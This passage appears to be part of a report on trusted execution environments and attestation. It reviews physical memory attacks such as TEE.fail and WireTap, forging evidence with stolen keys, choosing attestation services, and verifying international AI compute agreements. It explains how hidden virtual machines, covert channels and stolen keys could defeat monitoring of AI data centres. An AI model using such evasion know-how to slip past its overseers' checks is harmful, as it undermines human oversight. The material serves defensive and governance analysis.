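| BadRAM (2024) | AMD EPYC, third and fourth generations | Access to protected memory; forged reports | AMD updated its firmware |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel SGX on third-generation Xeon; AMD SEV-SNP | Reading and writing of protected memory | Intel and AMD: out of scope |
| WireTap (2025) | Intel SGX on third-generation Xeon | An attestation key; forged evidence | Intel: out of scope |
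| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel SGX and TDX on newer Xeons; AMD Zen 5 | Intel attestation keys and forged evidence; on AMD, a program's own signing keys | Intel and AMD: out of scope |

The Intel machines in the TEE.fail tests were fully up to date. The team also presented NVIDIA evidence from another computer as their own, and passed attestation while running AI workloads without any TEE. An operator could do the same with the bookkeeping agent's model.

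Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that the company's guarantees do not cover such attacks, and Intel has indicated that no microcode update can change how current processors encrypt memory. For Battering RAM, Intel points to an optional integrity mode on newer Xeons that adds protection. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigation for TEE.fail, and AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* says the same about Battering RAM.

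AMD sometimes fixes flaws that it considers out of scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) describes an attack that could let someone with physical access run their own code on the security processor, and AMD released updates for it anyway.

### When excluding physical attacks is acceptable

Makers exclude physical attacks partly because stronger protection limits how much memory a TEE can use. Chuang and colleagues explain that SGX on personal computers had stronger encryption but supported only 512 megabytes of encrypted memory. To support a terabyte on servers, Intel dropped protections against tampering and replaying old data.

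As Asad and colleagues explain, SEV-SNP is designed to resist a cloud company that attacks through the hypervisor, but it relies on the same company to guard the machine. That can be reasonable if different people control the software and the building, or if the company would lose far more than it could gain from an attack.

*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, written by someone who works at the blockchain company Ritual, notes that WireTap took less than 45 minutes and TEE.fail about 15, so even brief access is dangerous. But a Google data centre has armed guards, biometric checks and constant surveillance. An attacker would have to bring in the equipment, attach it to a running server and get the data out, and other people would probably notice. The same source quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on confidential computing at Google until 2025 and thinks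 it is a mistake to design the technology to exclude the host entirely. In her view, its purpose is "making compelled disclosure of customer data technically too expensive".

The firm can reasonably accept the exclusion if the bookkeeping agent's hosting company rents servers in a large cloud data centre, because the company's staff cannot touch them. If the company keeps its servers in its own office, the firm should assume that the company can read the bank password and forge evidence. The firm should assume the same of machine owners in networks that let them contribute anonymously.

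The firm also has to know where the server is, and ordinary attestation evidence does not show this. Google publishes the firmware for its confidential virtual machines, and Ritual notes that anyone can run it at home on a TDX machine and produce evidence that looks as if it came from Google's data centre.

### What a stolen attestation key allows

Someone who reads the memory of the server that runs the bookkeeping agent gets the data on that server. If they extract the server's attestation key, they can sign evidence for any measurement, even one of software that has never run in a TEE. The TEE.fail researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that they could "pretend that your data and code is running inside a CVM" (confidential virtual machine).

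The attacker could run an altered agent on an unprotected machine and use the stolen key to sign a report containing the approved measurement 5d20…e9, the firm's new nonce and the attacker's own connection key. The certificate chain would be valid, the firmware version acceptable and the debug setting off, so the report would pass all the verifier's checks and the firm would send its password. The attacker could do this to any number of firms, even if the server the key came from never handled their data.

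The attacker still has to get the firm to connect to the wrong machine. A dishonest hosting company can do this easily, but an outside thief would have to redirect the firm's traffic or join a network that accepts any machine with valid evidence.

These attacks do the most damage to networks whose machines share a secret, because one compromised machine can expose the others' data. The WireTap team used forged evidence to join a test version of Secret Network, which runs confidential programs on a blockchain, and received the secret seed that its machines share. In the TEE.fail work, Chuang and colleagues read one machine's private key from memory and used it to obtain the network's master key, which protects data across the whole network.

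TEE.fail also shows that evidence is no more trustworthy for looking plausible. The Ritual author describes a forged TDX report that received Intel's highest status, UpToDate, even though its measurements were meaningless. That status describes the platform's security version, and an attacker with a stolen key can claim it for an unprotected machine. A verifier that accepts only listed chips is better protected, because it rejects reports signed with a key from any other chip.

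### The chip maker's own keys

None of these attacks exposed a manufacturer's root key. Someone who stole one could forge attestation evidence without having a server. A list of approved chip numbers would not stop the thief, because they could certify a new key under a number already on the list.

A leak of the maker's root key would also be much harder to respond to than a leak of one chip's key, which the maker can handle by revoking one certificate. Relying parties would have to stop accepting every chip certified under the root key, including those of honest operators. The bookkeeping agent and all the others would stop working until the maker had a new root key and a trustworthy way to issue new certificates.

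Outsiders also do not know exactly which secrets chip makers keep. The Ritual author thinks that Intel and AMD almost certainly retain root key material for each processor they ship, but calls this speculation. If so, an insider, a thief or a government with legal power over the company might be able to obtain a particular chip's signing key.

### Signature algorithms that may not last

AMD signs SEV-SNP evidence with ECDSA, a signature algorithm based on elliptic curves, and Intel's attestation keys use it too. A large enough quantum computer could calculate an ECDSA private key from its public key, which would let an attacker forge evidence without access to any chip.

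Governments are urging a move to post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to resist attacks by quantum computers. The US standards agency, NIST, published its first post-quantum standards in 2024, including two for signatures. A relying party should prepare for a change of algorithm, but it does not need to reject current evidence just because the signatures are not post-quantum.

The agent's developer cannot solve this problem alone. Even if the agent created a post-quantum key inside the TEE and signed its messages with it, the firm would still rely on the processor's ECDSA signature to verify that the key belongs to the approved agent.

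The chip maker has to change the signature on the evidence, the certificates above it and the check on the firmware. AMD's firmware derives the signing key from a secret seed, so an update might be able to derive a post-quantum key from the same seed. The firmware check is harder to replace because, as Shen and Qin describe, start-up code in the chip performs it, and nobody can rewrite that code after manufacture. If an attacker could forge AMD's signature on firmware, the chip might load the attacker's version, whatever algorithm later signs the evidence.

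The makers gave no date for replacing ECDSA in their replies to the attacks above. A firm buying servers for long-term use should ask which signatures the maker can change by update and which are fixed in the chip. It should also make sure its verifier can accept a new algorithm and then refuse the old one, because an attacker can forge the weaker signature for as long as the verifier accepts both.

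Someone who records the firm's encrypted traffic today may be able to decrypt it later if its key exchange is vulnerable. A bank credential that expires in 15 minutes would be worthless by then, but the invoices might still be sensitive. Old evidence could also become easy to forge and backdate. The firm can guard against this by putting hashes of important evidence in a transparency log now, provided the log's history can be verified without relying on ECDSA.

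### What to do after a disclosure

Suppose researchers publish an attack on the processor that runs the bookkeeping agent. The firm needs to know whether the attack leaks data or also forges evidence, and whether its hosting company has the access that the attack requires. If the company does, the firm should respond in this order:

1. Revoke. The firm cancels the agent's bank credential and removes the affected chips from its list of accepted hardware. It should not wait for the maker, which can revoke a certificate only if it knows which chip has lost its key. Someone who has quietly extracted a key will not report it.
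2. Patch. The hosting company installs the fix, and the firm raises the lowest firmware version that it accepts. The version number alone may not be enough. AMD's August 2026 bulletin includes a Milan update that left the bootloader's version number unchanged. A separate bit in the evidence shows whether the fix is present, and the verifier has to check it. If no fix exists, the firm needs different hardware or a site where it trusts the physical security.
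3. Re-attest. The hosting company starts the agent from its published image in a new virtual machine, which creates new connection keys. The firm then repeats the full check with a new nonce. Restoring a saved copy of the old machine could bring back something that an attacker planted.
4. Rotate secrets. The firm issues a new bank credential and replaces every other secret that the old machine held. It does this only after the new machine has passed, since an attacker might read a new password sent to the old one. New secrets do not protect invoices that someone has already copied.
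5. Reassess past evidence. The firm identifies every decision that relied on the affected chips and looks for other support. A payment that also appears on the bank statement still happened. But if only the processor's signature shows that the payment check ran, the firm is back to relying on the hosting company's word. The firm should also have an auditor repeat any safety tests run on those chips.

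The last step has to cover the time before the public announcement. Schlüter and Shinde told AMD about Staleus in September 2025 and presented it in August 2026. Shen and Qin exploited a flaw that AMD had mentioned in a bulletin in 2021. Others may have known about either flaw during those periods.

Makers also release some fixes long before they explain them. AMD released the first updates for the flaw in November 2025, nine months before its August 2026 bulletin. The firm should therefore require new firmware soon after its release, even if the maker has not said what it fixes. Gloria Z recommends treating older versions as insecure as soon as a patch for a known flaw exists. To avoid stopping all work while the hosting company updates its servers, the firm could let the agent prepare payments that a person then sends.

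### Proving where a machine is

Current chips cannot resist a cheap interposer, so the most practical remedy is evidence of who has custody of the machine. Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement lets an operator sign a statement that it controls a particular processor, using an identifier that also appears in the processor's attestation evidence. A factory reset gives the processor a new identifier, so old endorsements no longer apply, and a key stolen before the reset will not satisfy a verifier that requires a current endorsement. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes the scheme as published but without finished tools, and reports no known equivalent for AMD SEV-SNP.

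Amazon's Nitro evidence already identifies Amazon as the operator, and Microsoft's Azure adds its own signature to evidence from Intel and AMD machines. Proof of Cloud, an alliance of companies that use TEEs, instead has people verify that a provider controls particular hardware. This does not require the provider's signature, but it is slow because somebody has to check each processor. The alliance also plans cryptographic checks and continuous monitoring, but these are not yet in operation.

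A reader of the Ritual author's article objected that this amounts to trusting Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The objection is partly right, because an endorsement from a dishonest operator is worthless. But the firm trusts the operator with less than before. It relies on the operator to keep interposers away from the servers, while the TEE still protects the agent from the operator's ordinary administrators and from anyone who breaks into the hypervisor. Every network that published a response to WireTap and TEE.fail either already restricted who could contribute machines or began to.

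### Using chips from two makers

The firm could run the payment check on both an AMD and an Intel machine and have the bank require a signature from each. An attacker would then have to break both to send an unauthorised payment. If each machine had an invented 5% chance of compromise in a year, and the two were independent, the chance of losing both would be

0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%.

Confidentiality gets worse, because each machine holds a copy of the invoices. The chance that at least one of them leaks would be

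1 − 0.95² = 9.75%.

Using chips from two makers therefore suits decisions that need protection from tampering. To protect secrets, the firm would have to split the data so that neither machine holds all of it, which makes the system slower and more complicated. Each machine should at least have its own payment key, so that a leak from one does not expose the other's.

The real risks are also less independent than in the calculation. TEE.fail affected both Intel and AMD, and a hosting company with physical access to both machines could attack both. The firm would gain more by placing the machines with different operators.

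### Open hardware

OpenTitan and Caliptra are open designs for a hardware root of trust, so outsiders can inspect them for mistakes. AMD published nothing about how Milan protects its root seed, so Shen and Qin had to reverse-engineer the chip to find the weakness. After AMD published part of its security processor's firmware in 2023, a researcher found several flaws in the code.

Gloria Z notes that some open designs are already in commercial products such as Chromebooks. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites a proposal to use OpenTitan or Caliptra in a separate processor that would monitor an AI chip. Ansari argues that such hardware should aim to make tampering evident, because preventing it entirely is unrealistic.

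An open design would not have stopped TEE.fail, which exploited the way the main processor encrypts memory. Publishing the design also does not show that the factory followed it, or that nobody kept a copy of the keys. Physically unclonable functions could help with the keys by deriving a secret from tiny differences between chips, so the maker does not have to generate and store it. The Trustless TEE Initiative is working on a signing chip of this kind, but that project alone will take four years, and a complete open TEE still needs a feasibility study.

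## Choosing who runs the attestation service

The bookkeeping firm can run a verifier on its own computer, but its bank, its suppliers and the tax office may prefer to have an attestation service read the evidence and report the outcome. Whoever controls the service can make any program look approved, so the choice of operator matters as much as the choice of chip.

### What the service does

An attestation service has five tasks:

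- It keeps reference values and the chip makers' root keys.
- It appraises evidence against those values and a policy.
- It signs the result.
- It publishes revocations when it withdraws its approval of a release, a chip or an earlier result.
- It answers for mistakes by explaining what went wrong and, ideally, paying for the damage.

An attestation service needs to protect its stored reference values as carefully as its signing process. Veraison, an open-source project for building attestation services, has one component that accepts reference values and root keys from outside suppliers and another that appraises evidence. An attacker who adds a false reference value to the first component can get correctly signed approvals from the second. Asad and colleagues say a verifier should carry its own copy of AMD's root key, because an attacker on the network could replace a copy downloaded for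 each check.

Chip makers often write part of the verifier. Intel, for example, supplies libraries for checking evidence from its own chips. *TrustMee* (2026) proposes that the attester send such code with its evidence. The service would measure the code, run it in a sandbox, apply its own policy and sign a result that identifies the code. The bank could then reject results that depend on code it does not accept. With either arrangement, a mistake in one chip maker's code can affect many otherwise unrelated services.

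### Audits and liability in older trust services

Web certificate authorities do a similar job to attestation services, since visitors rely on a website's certificate without looking at it. Browser makers decide which authorities to accept and require them to be audited every year, and an authority that the main browsers reject can sell few certificates. A bank, by contrast, has to draw up its own list of acceptable attestation services.

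The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 910/2014* (2014), known as eIDAS, sets stricter rules for services such as issuing certificates, electronic seals and time stamps. A provider can apply for "qualified" status, which requires an outside assessment and approval by a national supervisor. Each member state publishes a machine-readable list of its qualified providers. These providers must have enough money or insurance to cover claims, and must report serious security breaches within 24 hours. Member states must set the maximum fine for a company that breaks the rules to at least €5 million or 1% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

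Intel Trust Authority, the chip maker's own attestation service, has very different terms. Intel provides the service "as is", and Delaware law governs the agreement, which Intel may change without notice (Intel, 2025).

| | Web certificate authority | Qualified trust service in the EU | Intel Trust Authority, terms of June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can exclude it | Browser makers | National supervisor | Each relying party, for itself |
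| Outside checks | Yearly audits | An audit at least every 24 months, and more if the supervisor wants them | Customers can request a cryptographic report on the software that issued a token |
| Liability | Depends largely on contracts | The provider must prove that it was not at fault | $25,000 in total, with a few exceptions |
| Closure | Depends largely on contracts | Three months' notice to the supervisor, and a plan for continuing the service | Written notice, with no minimum period |

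Suppose a false result leads the firm to release its bank password and lose €60,000. If the firm has the agreement with Intel, it can normally recover no more than $25,000, and the terms also exclude indirect losses. If the hosting company has the agreement, the firm may have no contract with Intel.

A qualified provider under eIDAS would be liable to anyone, customer or not, whom it harmed by negligently or deliberately breaching the regulation. It could limit this liability by announcing in advance, for example, that nobody should rely on its results for payments above €10,000.

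### The legal status of a result in the EU

The eIDAS list of trust services is closed, and appraising evidence from a TEE is not on it. So a company cannot become a qualified provider of attestation results as such, but it could use two existing categories of trust service.

A qualified electronic seal is the company equivalent of a personal signature. If an attestation service put one on its results, a court would presume that a result came from the service and that nobody had altered it, but not that the appraisal was correct. The firm could easily prove that the service had approved the agent, but would still have to argue about whether the approval was justified.

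The other category is the "electronic attestation of attributes", meant for things like professional licences. A qualified attestation of this kind has the same legal effect as a lawfully issued paper one. The European Union defines an attribute as a characteristic, quality, right or permission of a person "or of an object". A provider could argue that a server is an object and that the software it has loaded is a characteristic. The argument is strained, because the rules for issuing these attestations centre on the identity and attributes of the person or company that receives them.

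EU law does give a related kind of result an official role in the European Digital Identity Wallet, an app that holds a person's official identity data and documents. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2979*, as amended in July 2026, the wallet's provider must check that the app is intact and sign a statement saying so. The statement must expire less than 24 hours after the check, and only the provider can revoke it. Before issuing identity data to the wallet, an authority verifies the signature against an official list of wallet providers.

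Some people feared that the EU's digital wallet rules would let Apple and Google decide whose phone was acceptable. In an August 2026 letter, *EU Digital Wallet and Digital Sovereignty feedback*, a European Commission official replied that the framework does not designate any commercial integrity service. The wallet provider therefore vouches for its own app, but each member state has to certify its wallet. A company that hosts a bookkeeping agent has no comparable certification, and the wallet rules do not cover servers or AI agents.

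### Five candidates

| Who runs the verifier | Conflict of interest | If someone compromises it | If a government coerces it | If it closes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The relying party | None in its own decisions, but others have little reason to believe its results | The harm stays with one organisation | The harm stays with one organisation | Only its own checks stop |
| The cloud host | It vouches for its own machines | The attacker can get false machines approved for all its customers | One order can cover both the machine and the verdict | Customers lose the server and the verifier together |
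| The chip maker | A bad verdict on its chips hurts its sales | The attacker can issue false results to everyone who accepts the service | It may have to issue false results or cut off a country | Every user has to move to another verifier |
| An independent company | The operators it judges may also be its paying customers | The same, possibly across several makers' chips | This depends on the country it is in | Results stop unless another company takes over |
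| Open software such as Veraison | Contributors may favour their own products, and whoever runs it has interests too | A malicious change can spread to every service that installs it | There is no central operator to coerce, but each service has one | Anyone can keep using the code, but security fixes may stop |

A firm has the most control when it runs its own verifier. Cohere's customers do this on AMD servers, with NVIDIA as the only outside verifier. A failure at GitHub, which hosts the signed policies, could delay an update, but GitHub could not forge one. However, the customer's program signs its result with a key that exists only while the program is running, so the result is a record for the customer and would not persuade the customer's bank.

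The cloud host is the weakest candidate. The Secret Network Foundation points out that in an ordinary cloud setup, the company that hosts a program also signs the documents stating that the program is genuine. Sokolov compares good attestation to an aircraft's flight recorder, which someone other than the airline builds, seals and later opens. A cloud host that appraises its own machines lacks that independence. It is still best placed to confirm whether a machine is in its data centre. As with a Nitro Enclave, its verifier can also protect the firm against a hosting company that only rents the servers.

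### How neutral Intel Trust Authority is

Intel describes Intel Trust Authority as a "neutral third-party verifier". It checks evidence from Intel SGX, Intel TDX, TPMs and NVIDIA GPUs. According to Intel's *What's New*, the service became free in June 2025 for customers using TEEs in Microsoft's, Google's or IBM's cloud.

Intel is independent of the cloud host, but it makes the chips being verified. It decides which firmware counts as up to date and which attacks are out of scope, and it has a commercial reason to be lenient about both. A stricter verifier might refuse every Intel server outside a guarded data centre, because Intel treats physical attacks like TEE.fail as out of scope.

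A firm that already relies on an Intel processor doesn't have to trust another party to use Intel's verifier. Intel could already deceive the firm by misusing its root key, without issuing a false token. However, the verifier gives attackers another target, because a thief who stole its signing key could approve any machine without tampering with a chip.

Intel addresses this risk with Faithful Verification. A customer submits a token and receives evidence that each part of the service that produced it ran the expected code in an SGX enclave. This helps against a dishonest employee or an intruder who alters the service's software, but not against someone who can forge SGX evidence, which WireTap and TEE.fail showed is possible, because the evidence about the verifier comes from the same family of hardware that the verifier checks.

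Intel's attestation service is not available to customers living in mainland China, and Intel reserves the right to suspend access to comply with local laws. Intel forbids customers from uploading content in support of national security or foreign policy objectives, which would rule out many government uses.

The operator of an attestation service may also shut it down. Intel's *SGX Attestation Service Utilizing EPID* records that the company shut down an earlier attestation service, including every version of its API, on 2 April 2025. Intel had advised users to move to Intel Trust Authority or to a method that lets them check evidence themselves. Many of the chips that used the old service were no longer supported. A firm should make sure, before any shutdown, that its agent can switch to another verifier.

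### What Veraison provides

Veraison began inside the chip designer Arm. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group within the Linux Foundation, announced the project's move there in *The CCC Welcomes the Veraison Project* (2022). Arm's *Veraison* describes the project as a set of reusable components for building verifiers. In a short talk, the Veraison project explained that it does not offer one service for everyone because users need different business relationships and have to follow different national rules. If each user built a verifier from scratch, quality would vary and the cost would keep newcomers out.

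Somebody has to run the components, keep the reference values correct and pay if a result is wrong. Linaro, a company that develops software for Arm chips, runs a public verifier built from Veraison. Arm's *Use the verification service* describes it as a service for emulated Arm machines, so it is for development, not for protecting payments. The Veraison project warns that its ready-made Docker installation is not hardened and cannot handle heavy traffic. In September 2025 its documentation listed several of Arm's evidence formats and TPMs, but neither SEV-SNP nor TDX, so the bookkeeping firm would need to confirm that Veraison supports its AMD server before choosing it.

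An independent company could run such software and offer the guarantees that the software lacks. Its income would most likely come from the companies that operate agents, which would prefer a verifier that rarely rejects their agents. Certificate authorities have the same problem, since websites pay for certificates and visitors bear the risk. Yearly fees from banks and other relying parties would give the company a better incentive, but it would have more trouble finding banks willing to pay for a service that their competitors could use for free.

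### DigiNotar and the danger of a single issuer

In the summer of 2011, an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority that also supplied the Dutch government, and issued more than 500 false certificates. Someone used one of them to impersonate Google and intercept the traffic of about 300,000 users, almost all in Iran. Google had never been DigiNotar's customer, but browsers accepted a certificate for any website from any authority on their list, so the weakest authority put every website at risk.

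DigiNotar, which had passed its audits, discovered the intrusion in July. It revoked the false certificates it found, missed the one for Google, and did not warn the public. The fraud came to light in late August, when a user in Iran reported a warning from Google's Chrome browser, which had a built-in list of the keys that Google's sites should use. Browser makers then removed DigiNotar from their lists of trusted certificate authorities, so browsers also rejected its legitimate certificates, including those on Dutch government websites. A court declared the company bankrupt in September.

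Google's engineers responded with Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for web certificates. Chrome has required new certificates to be logged since 2018. A website's owner can search the logs for certificates it never ordered. In 2015, the logs exposed certificates for Google's domains that Symantec, then one of the largest authorities, had issued without permission.

An attestation service could log each result with the measurement and the chip's identifier, but omit the relying party's name for privacy. The bookkeeping agent's developer could then check the log for approvals of its release on machines that none of its customers use. The service should also log changes to its reference values and policies, because one false entry in them can produce many false results.

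DigiNotar's collapse also shows that somebody must be able to cut off a failed issuer quickly. The European Union now requires browser makers to recognise qualified website certificates, but lets them take precautions when they have substantiated concerns about a breach. They must report this to the Commission and the supervisor without undue delay. A bank likewise needs to be able to drop an attestation service overnight and switch to another.

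### Requiring three of five verifiers to agree

The bank could accept an agent only if at least three of five verifiers approve it. *Preregistered Belief Revision Contracts* (2026) gives the general formula. If each of K verifiers has an independent chance p of compromise, the chance that an attacker can obtain k false approvals is at most

Σ C(K, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)ᴷ⁻ʲ, added up from j = k to j = K,

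where C(K, j) is the number of ways to choose j verifiers out of K. With five verifiers and an invented 5% chance of compromise each, the terms are:

- exactly three compromised: 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² ≈ 0.1128%
- exactly four: 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 ≈ 0.0030%
- all five: 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.00003%

The total is about 0.12%, compared with 5% for a single verifier. If the bank instead accepted an approval from any one of the five, as browsers did with certificate authorities in 2011, the chance would rise to

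1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 22.6%.

Requiring all five verifiers to agree would make fraud even less likely, but one broken or coerced verifier could then block every honest agent. If only three must agree, the bank can still verify agents when two verifiers are offline. The bank's software must check the verifiers' signatures itself rather than trust an agent's claim that three verifiers approved it, and it must count repeated approvals from one verifier only once.

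The formula also assumes that an uncompromised verifier never approves a false claim. A stolen chip maker's key breaks this assumption, because all five verifiers will honestly find that the forged evidence has a valid signature and the correct measurement. If the theft also has a 5% chance, the chance of a false approval becomes

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0012 ≈ 5.1%.

The vote has nearly eliminated the risk from dishonest verifiers, but the total risk is again about what the bank would have accepted from a single verifier. With fifty verifiers, it would still be at least 5%. The same happens if all five verifiers keep their signing keys in one manufacturer's TEEs and someone finds a way to read the keys.

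The verifiers in some systems are less independent than their number suggests. In the network that Patidar and colleagues describe, several validators collect evidence from each machine so that no single party can manipulate the results. The validators have no access to Intel Trust Authority, so they all forward the evidence to one key server, which has Intel check it. The validators can catch a machine that sends an old nonce, but a false result from the key server or Intel would reach all of them. The Secret Network Foundation also advertises "multiple independent appraisals" of one machine, but Intel signs every token, even though the policies may come from different parties.

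Before treating five verifiers as independent, the bank should ask who owns each one, whose checking code it runs, where it keeps its signing key and which government can give it orders. To guard against theft of a chip maker's key, the bank would also have to require evidence from a chip by a second maker.

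## Attestation between states and what it shows about a whole data centre

A government that has signed an AI agreement with a rival needs to know what all the chips in the rival's data centres are doing, whereas the bookkeeping firm only wants to know what one agent is running. Suppose two states agree that neither will train a very large model without the other's consent, and one declares that it uses a data centre with 10,000 GPUs only to answer users' requests with approved models. The other state's inspectors must verify this without seeing the models' weights or the users' messages.

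A state may cheat for military advantage rather than to save money, as a hosting company might. The state has had physical access to the machines since before the inspectors arrived, and it may have influence over a chip maker. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) assumes the worst case, in which a government and all its domestic companies cheat together. The inspecting state may be just as hostile and could use its monitoring equipment to steal model weights.

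A state that stays in an agreement while breaking it has to avoid getting caught. Cankaya uses a rule from cryptography for such an adversary. Cheating does not pay when

probability of detection × cost of getting caught > expected gain.

Inspectors can therefore rely on random checks and do not have to make cheating impossible. But a failed check does not prove cheating, because a software bug or a cosmic ray can also change a hash. A cheating state could blame one of these, so the two states need to agree in advance how they will investigate a failed check.

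### Accuracy, compliance and completeness

Gloria Z divides the inspectors' task into three claims:

- Accuracy: each workload that the state declares is what the state says it is. For example, the named model really produced the answers.
- Compliance: the declared workloads follow the rules, such as using only approved models.
- Completeness: the state has left nothing undeclared.

Attestation helps with accuracy and compliance. The servers could run measured software that logs hashes of the model, input and output for each job, refuses unapproved models and sends every request through a safety filter. Inspectors who have reviewed the source code could then check the evidence remotely, much as a customer of a private AI service does. This assumes that the state cannot break the hardware or obtain the manufacturer's keys.

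Attestation does not show that a data centre has declared all its workloads, because the evidence covers only one confidential virtual machine. The hypervisor can start a second one with a different model and no logging. Since the hardware isolates the two, the first cannot detect the second. Every declared workload could pass inspection while the second virtual machine helps to train a forbidden model.

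### How much a state can do with 1% of its chips

Gloria Z gives an example in which each of the 10,000 GPUs performs 10¹⁵ operations a second and the state hides 1% of the total:

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.01 = 10¹⁷ hidden operations a second

10²⁴ / 10¹⁷ = 10⁷ seconds ≈ 116 days

The figure of 10²⁴ operations is the "strict threshold" in a treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Gloria Z rounds the result to 100 days and calls it a rough estimate.

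The calculation assumes that the hidden chips work at full speed. Baker, Kulp and colleagues note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that training commonly achieves about half of a chip's theoretical maximum, which would extend the time to about 231 days. But a state may have more than one data centre, and Harack, Trager and colleagues cautiously assume in *Verification for International AI Governance* (July 2025) that training across several sites will lose little efficiency. If so, a state that hid 1% of the chips in ten such data centres would need 12 days at full speed, or about 23 at half speed.

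### Power, network and memory checks

Electricity meters can show that chips are active, but not how much useful work they do. Baker and colleagues report that AI chips use anywhere from less than 1% to about 90% of their capacity, depending on the task and the software. One of their methods therefore calculates how much chip time the declared work should have taken:

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations / (maximum operations per hour × assumed utilisation)

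The inspectors estimate how many chip-hours the declared work should take and compare this with the chip-hours recorded by the meters. A small error in the assumed utilisation can hide a 1% diversion. If the inspectors assume 50% utilisation and the state's engineers achieve 50.5%, the declared work takes only 99% of the expected time, and the rest is free for secret use. If an honest state achieves only 49.5%, it will appear to be hiding 1%. Ordinary variation can be just as large. When Meta trained Llama 3, throughput varied by 1 to 2% with the time of day. Power monitoring is therefore better at detecting a state that hides 20% of its chips than one that hides 1%.

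Inspectors can also monitor the network with taps, devices that copy or hash the data passing through a cable. A tap can observe more the closer it is to the chips, but links between AI chips are hard to tap because they carry terabytes a second and their designs are often proprietary. Links between servers are slower, at around 100 gigabytes a second, but a full copy of that traffic would still fill a one-terabyte drive in 10 seconds.

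Taps also conflict with confidential computing, because the encryption that protects the bookkeeping firm from its hosting company would make inspectors' work harder. Baker and colleagues point out that a tap between chips is useful only if the traffic is unencrypted or the inspectors' equipment has the key. They suggest giving the key only to analysis chips that the inspected state supervises, or turning confidential computing off in normal operation.

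In a memory challenge, the inspectors' device requests randomly chosen pieces of data that a server should hold, and times the response. Cankaya gives about 70 to 200 nanoseconds for reading a server's own memory and 1,000 to 2,000 for fetching the data from another server. Inspectors can also fill the memory with random data and then challenge it, to show that it has no room for a hidden model. This takes tens of minutes for the working memory of a group of servers and hours for their drives, so it would interrupt normal work. Cankaya treats memory challenges as optional and knows of no demonstration that a probe on the network can distinguish one server's memory from another's.

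### Recomputing random samples

Inspectors can test accuracy by repeating some of the declared computations. If a share p of the records is false and the inspectors check n at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If 1% of records are false, checking 300 at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one false record. If 0.1% are false, the same chance takes 3,000 checks. The number of checks needed doesn't grow with the size of the data centre, so at large scale inspectors need to check only a small share of the records.

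Sampling from the state's own list can reveal false entries, but never a workload that the state left off the list. Cankaya addresses this by taking samples from a record of all the traffic that enters or leaves a group of servers:

1. A simple, non-programmable tap hashes the traffic. It does not interpret the contents, and the inspected state keeps a readable copy.
2. An optical splitter sends the hashes to both states. The inspected state recalculates them from its own copy, to make sure that the tap is not sending out anything else.
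3. Later, the inspecting state picks some hashes at random. The inspected state must enter the matching data into a sealed checking facility at the same site. If it cannot, it has failed the check.
4. At least three sets of computers repeat the work and test it against the rules. Each state trusts one set, and a third party trusts another. A result leaves the facility only if they agree.

A secret virtual machine would have to send its results through the tap, and inspectors who sampled that traffic would find no declared computation that reproduced it. The state might instead try to send data out by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya aims to keep such channels below some thousands of bits a second, because eliminating them is much harder. At 1,000 bits a second, smuggling out a 100-gigabyte model would take about 25 years. But the same channel could carry around 125 characters of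 text a second, enough to send out the answers of a model used in secret.

Recomputation has to give exactly the same result, or the inspectors cannot distinguish cheating from rounding errors. These errors vary slightly with the order in which AI chips add numbers. The inspected state therefore has to record the type of chip, the software versions, how it divided the model among chips, and how many requests it processed together. Cankaya has demonstrated exact replay in software for Qwen3 4B, a small model, but the program is not yet optimised for speed.

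Training is harder to check because the inspected state also supplies the code. Baker and colleagues describe a fake training program that copies finished weights hidden in its data. Running it again would reproduce the declared result, even though no training took place. Inspectors would therefore have to examine the code and data too, but reliable methods for this are unfinished.

Zero-knowledge proofs could replace the checking facility, and Cankaya keeps them as a backup in case they become efficient enough. They are now fast enough to check a sample of replies. At FlashProve's speed of 110 tokens a second, one H100 could prove 3,000 replies of 1,024 tokens each in about eight hours. Checking sampled replies would not cover training, and inspectors would still have to make sure that their sample came from a complete record.

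### A data centre that both states can check

Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that the states build, maintain and guard together. The inspected state's own data centres would produce hashes of their code and data while operating. The inspected state would later send the encrypted originals to the neutral site, where the inspecting state's secret tests would run on them. The hashes would show that the originals were genuine, and only the test results would leave the site.

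In a stricter version, hardware encrypts a newly trained model with a key from each state. The state that trained the model cannot use it until the tests are over and the inspecting state releases its key. The inspecting state can therefore delay a rival's lawful model by withholding its key.

Cankaya prefers to keep the checking facility inside the inspected state's own data centre, so that secrets never leave the site, even in encrypted form. But every data centre then needs its own facility, and each facility is another place where secrets could leak. Baker and colleagues allow the facility to be on site or elsewhere. In their version, the inspecting state supplies and operates the computers, while the inspected state controls the building around them and everything that leaves it.

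### Whether to rely on TEEs at all

| | Role of TEEs | What could be ready soonest | What would take longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harack and colleagues | One of two ways to produce trustworthy hashes; the other is new network hardware | Confidential computing on existing chips; separate monitoring devices, perhaps within months | New security features inside AI chips: several years |
| Baker and colleagues | Part of one layer out of six | Whistleblower programmes and interviews | Secure AI chips, which may mean replacing millions of existing ones |
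| Cankaya | None | Taps and splitters based on existing products | Zero-knowledge proofs that reproduce a chip's exact rounding |

Harack and colleagues are the most hopeful about TEEs. They conclude that states cannot verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing today but could within a few years of serious effort, and that existing confidential computing might allow a quick start. They also warn that a state with strong hacking abilities might find flaws in existing confidential computing.

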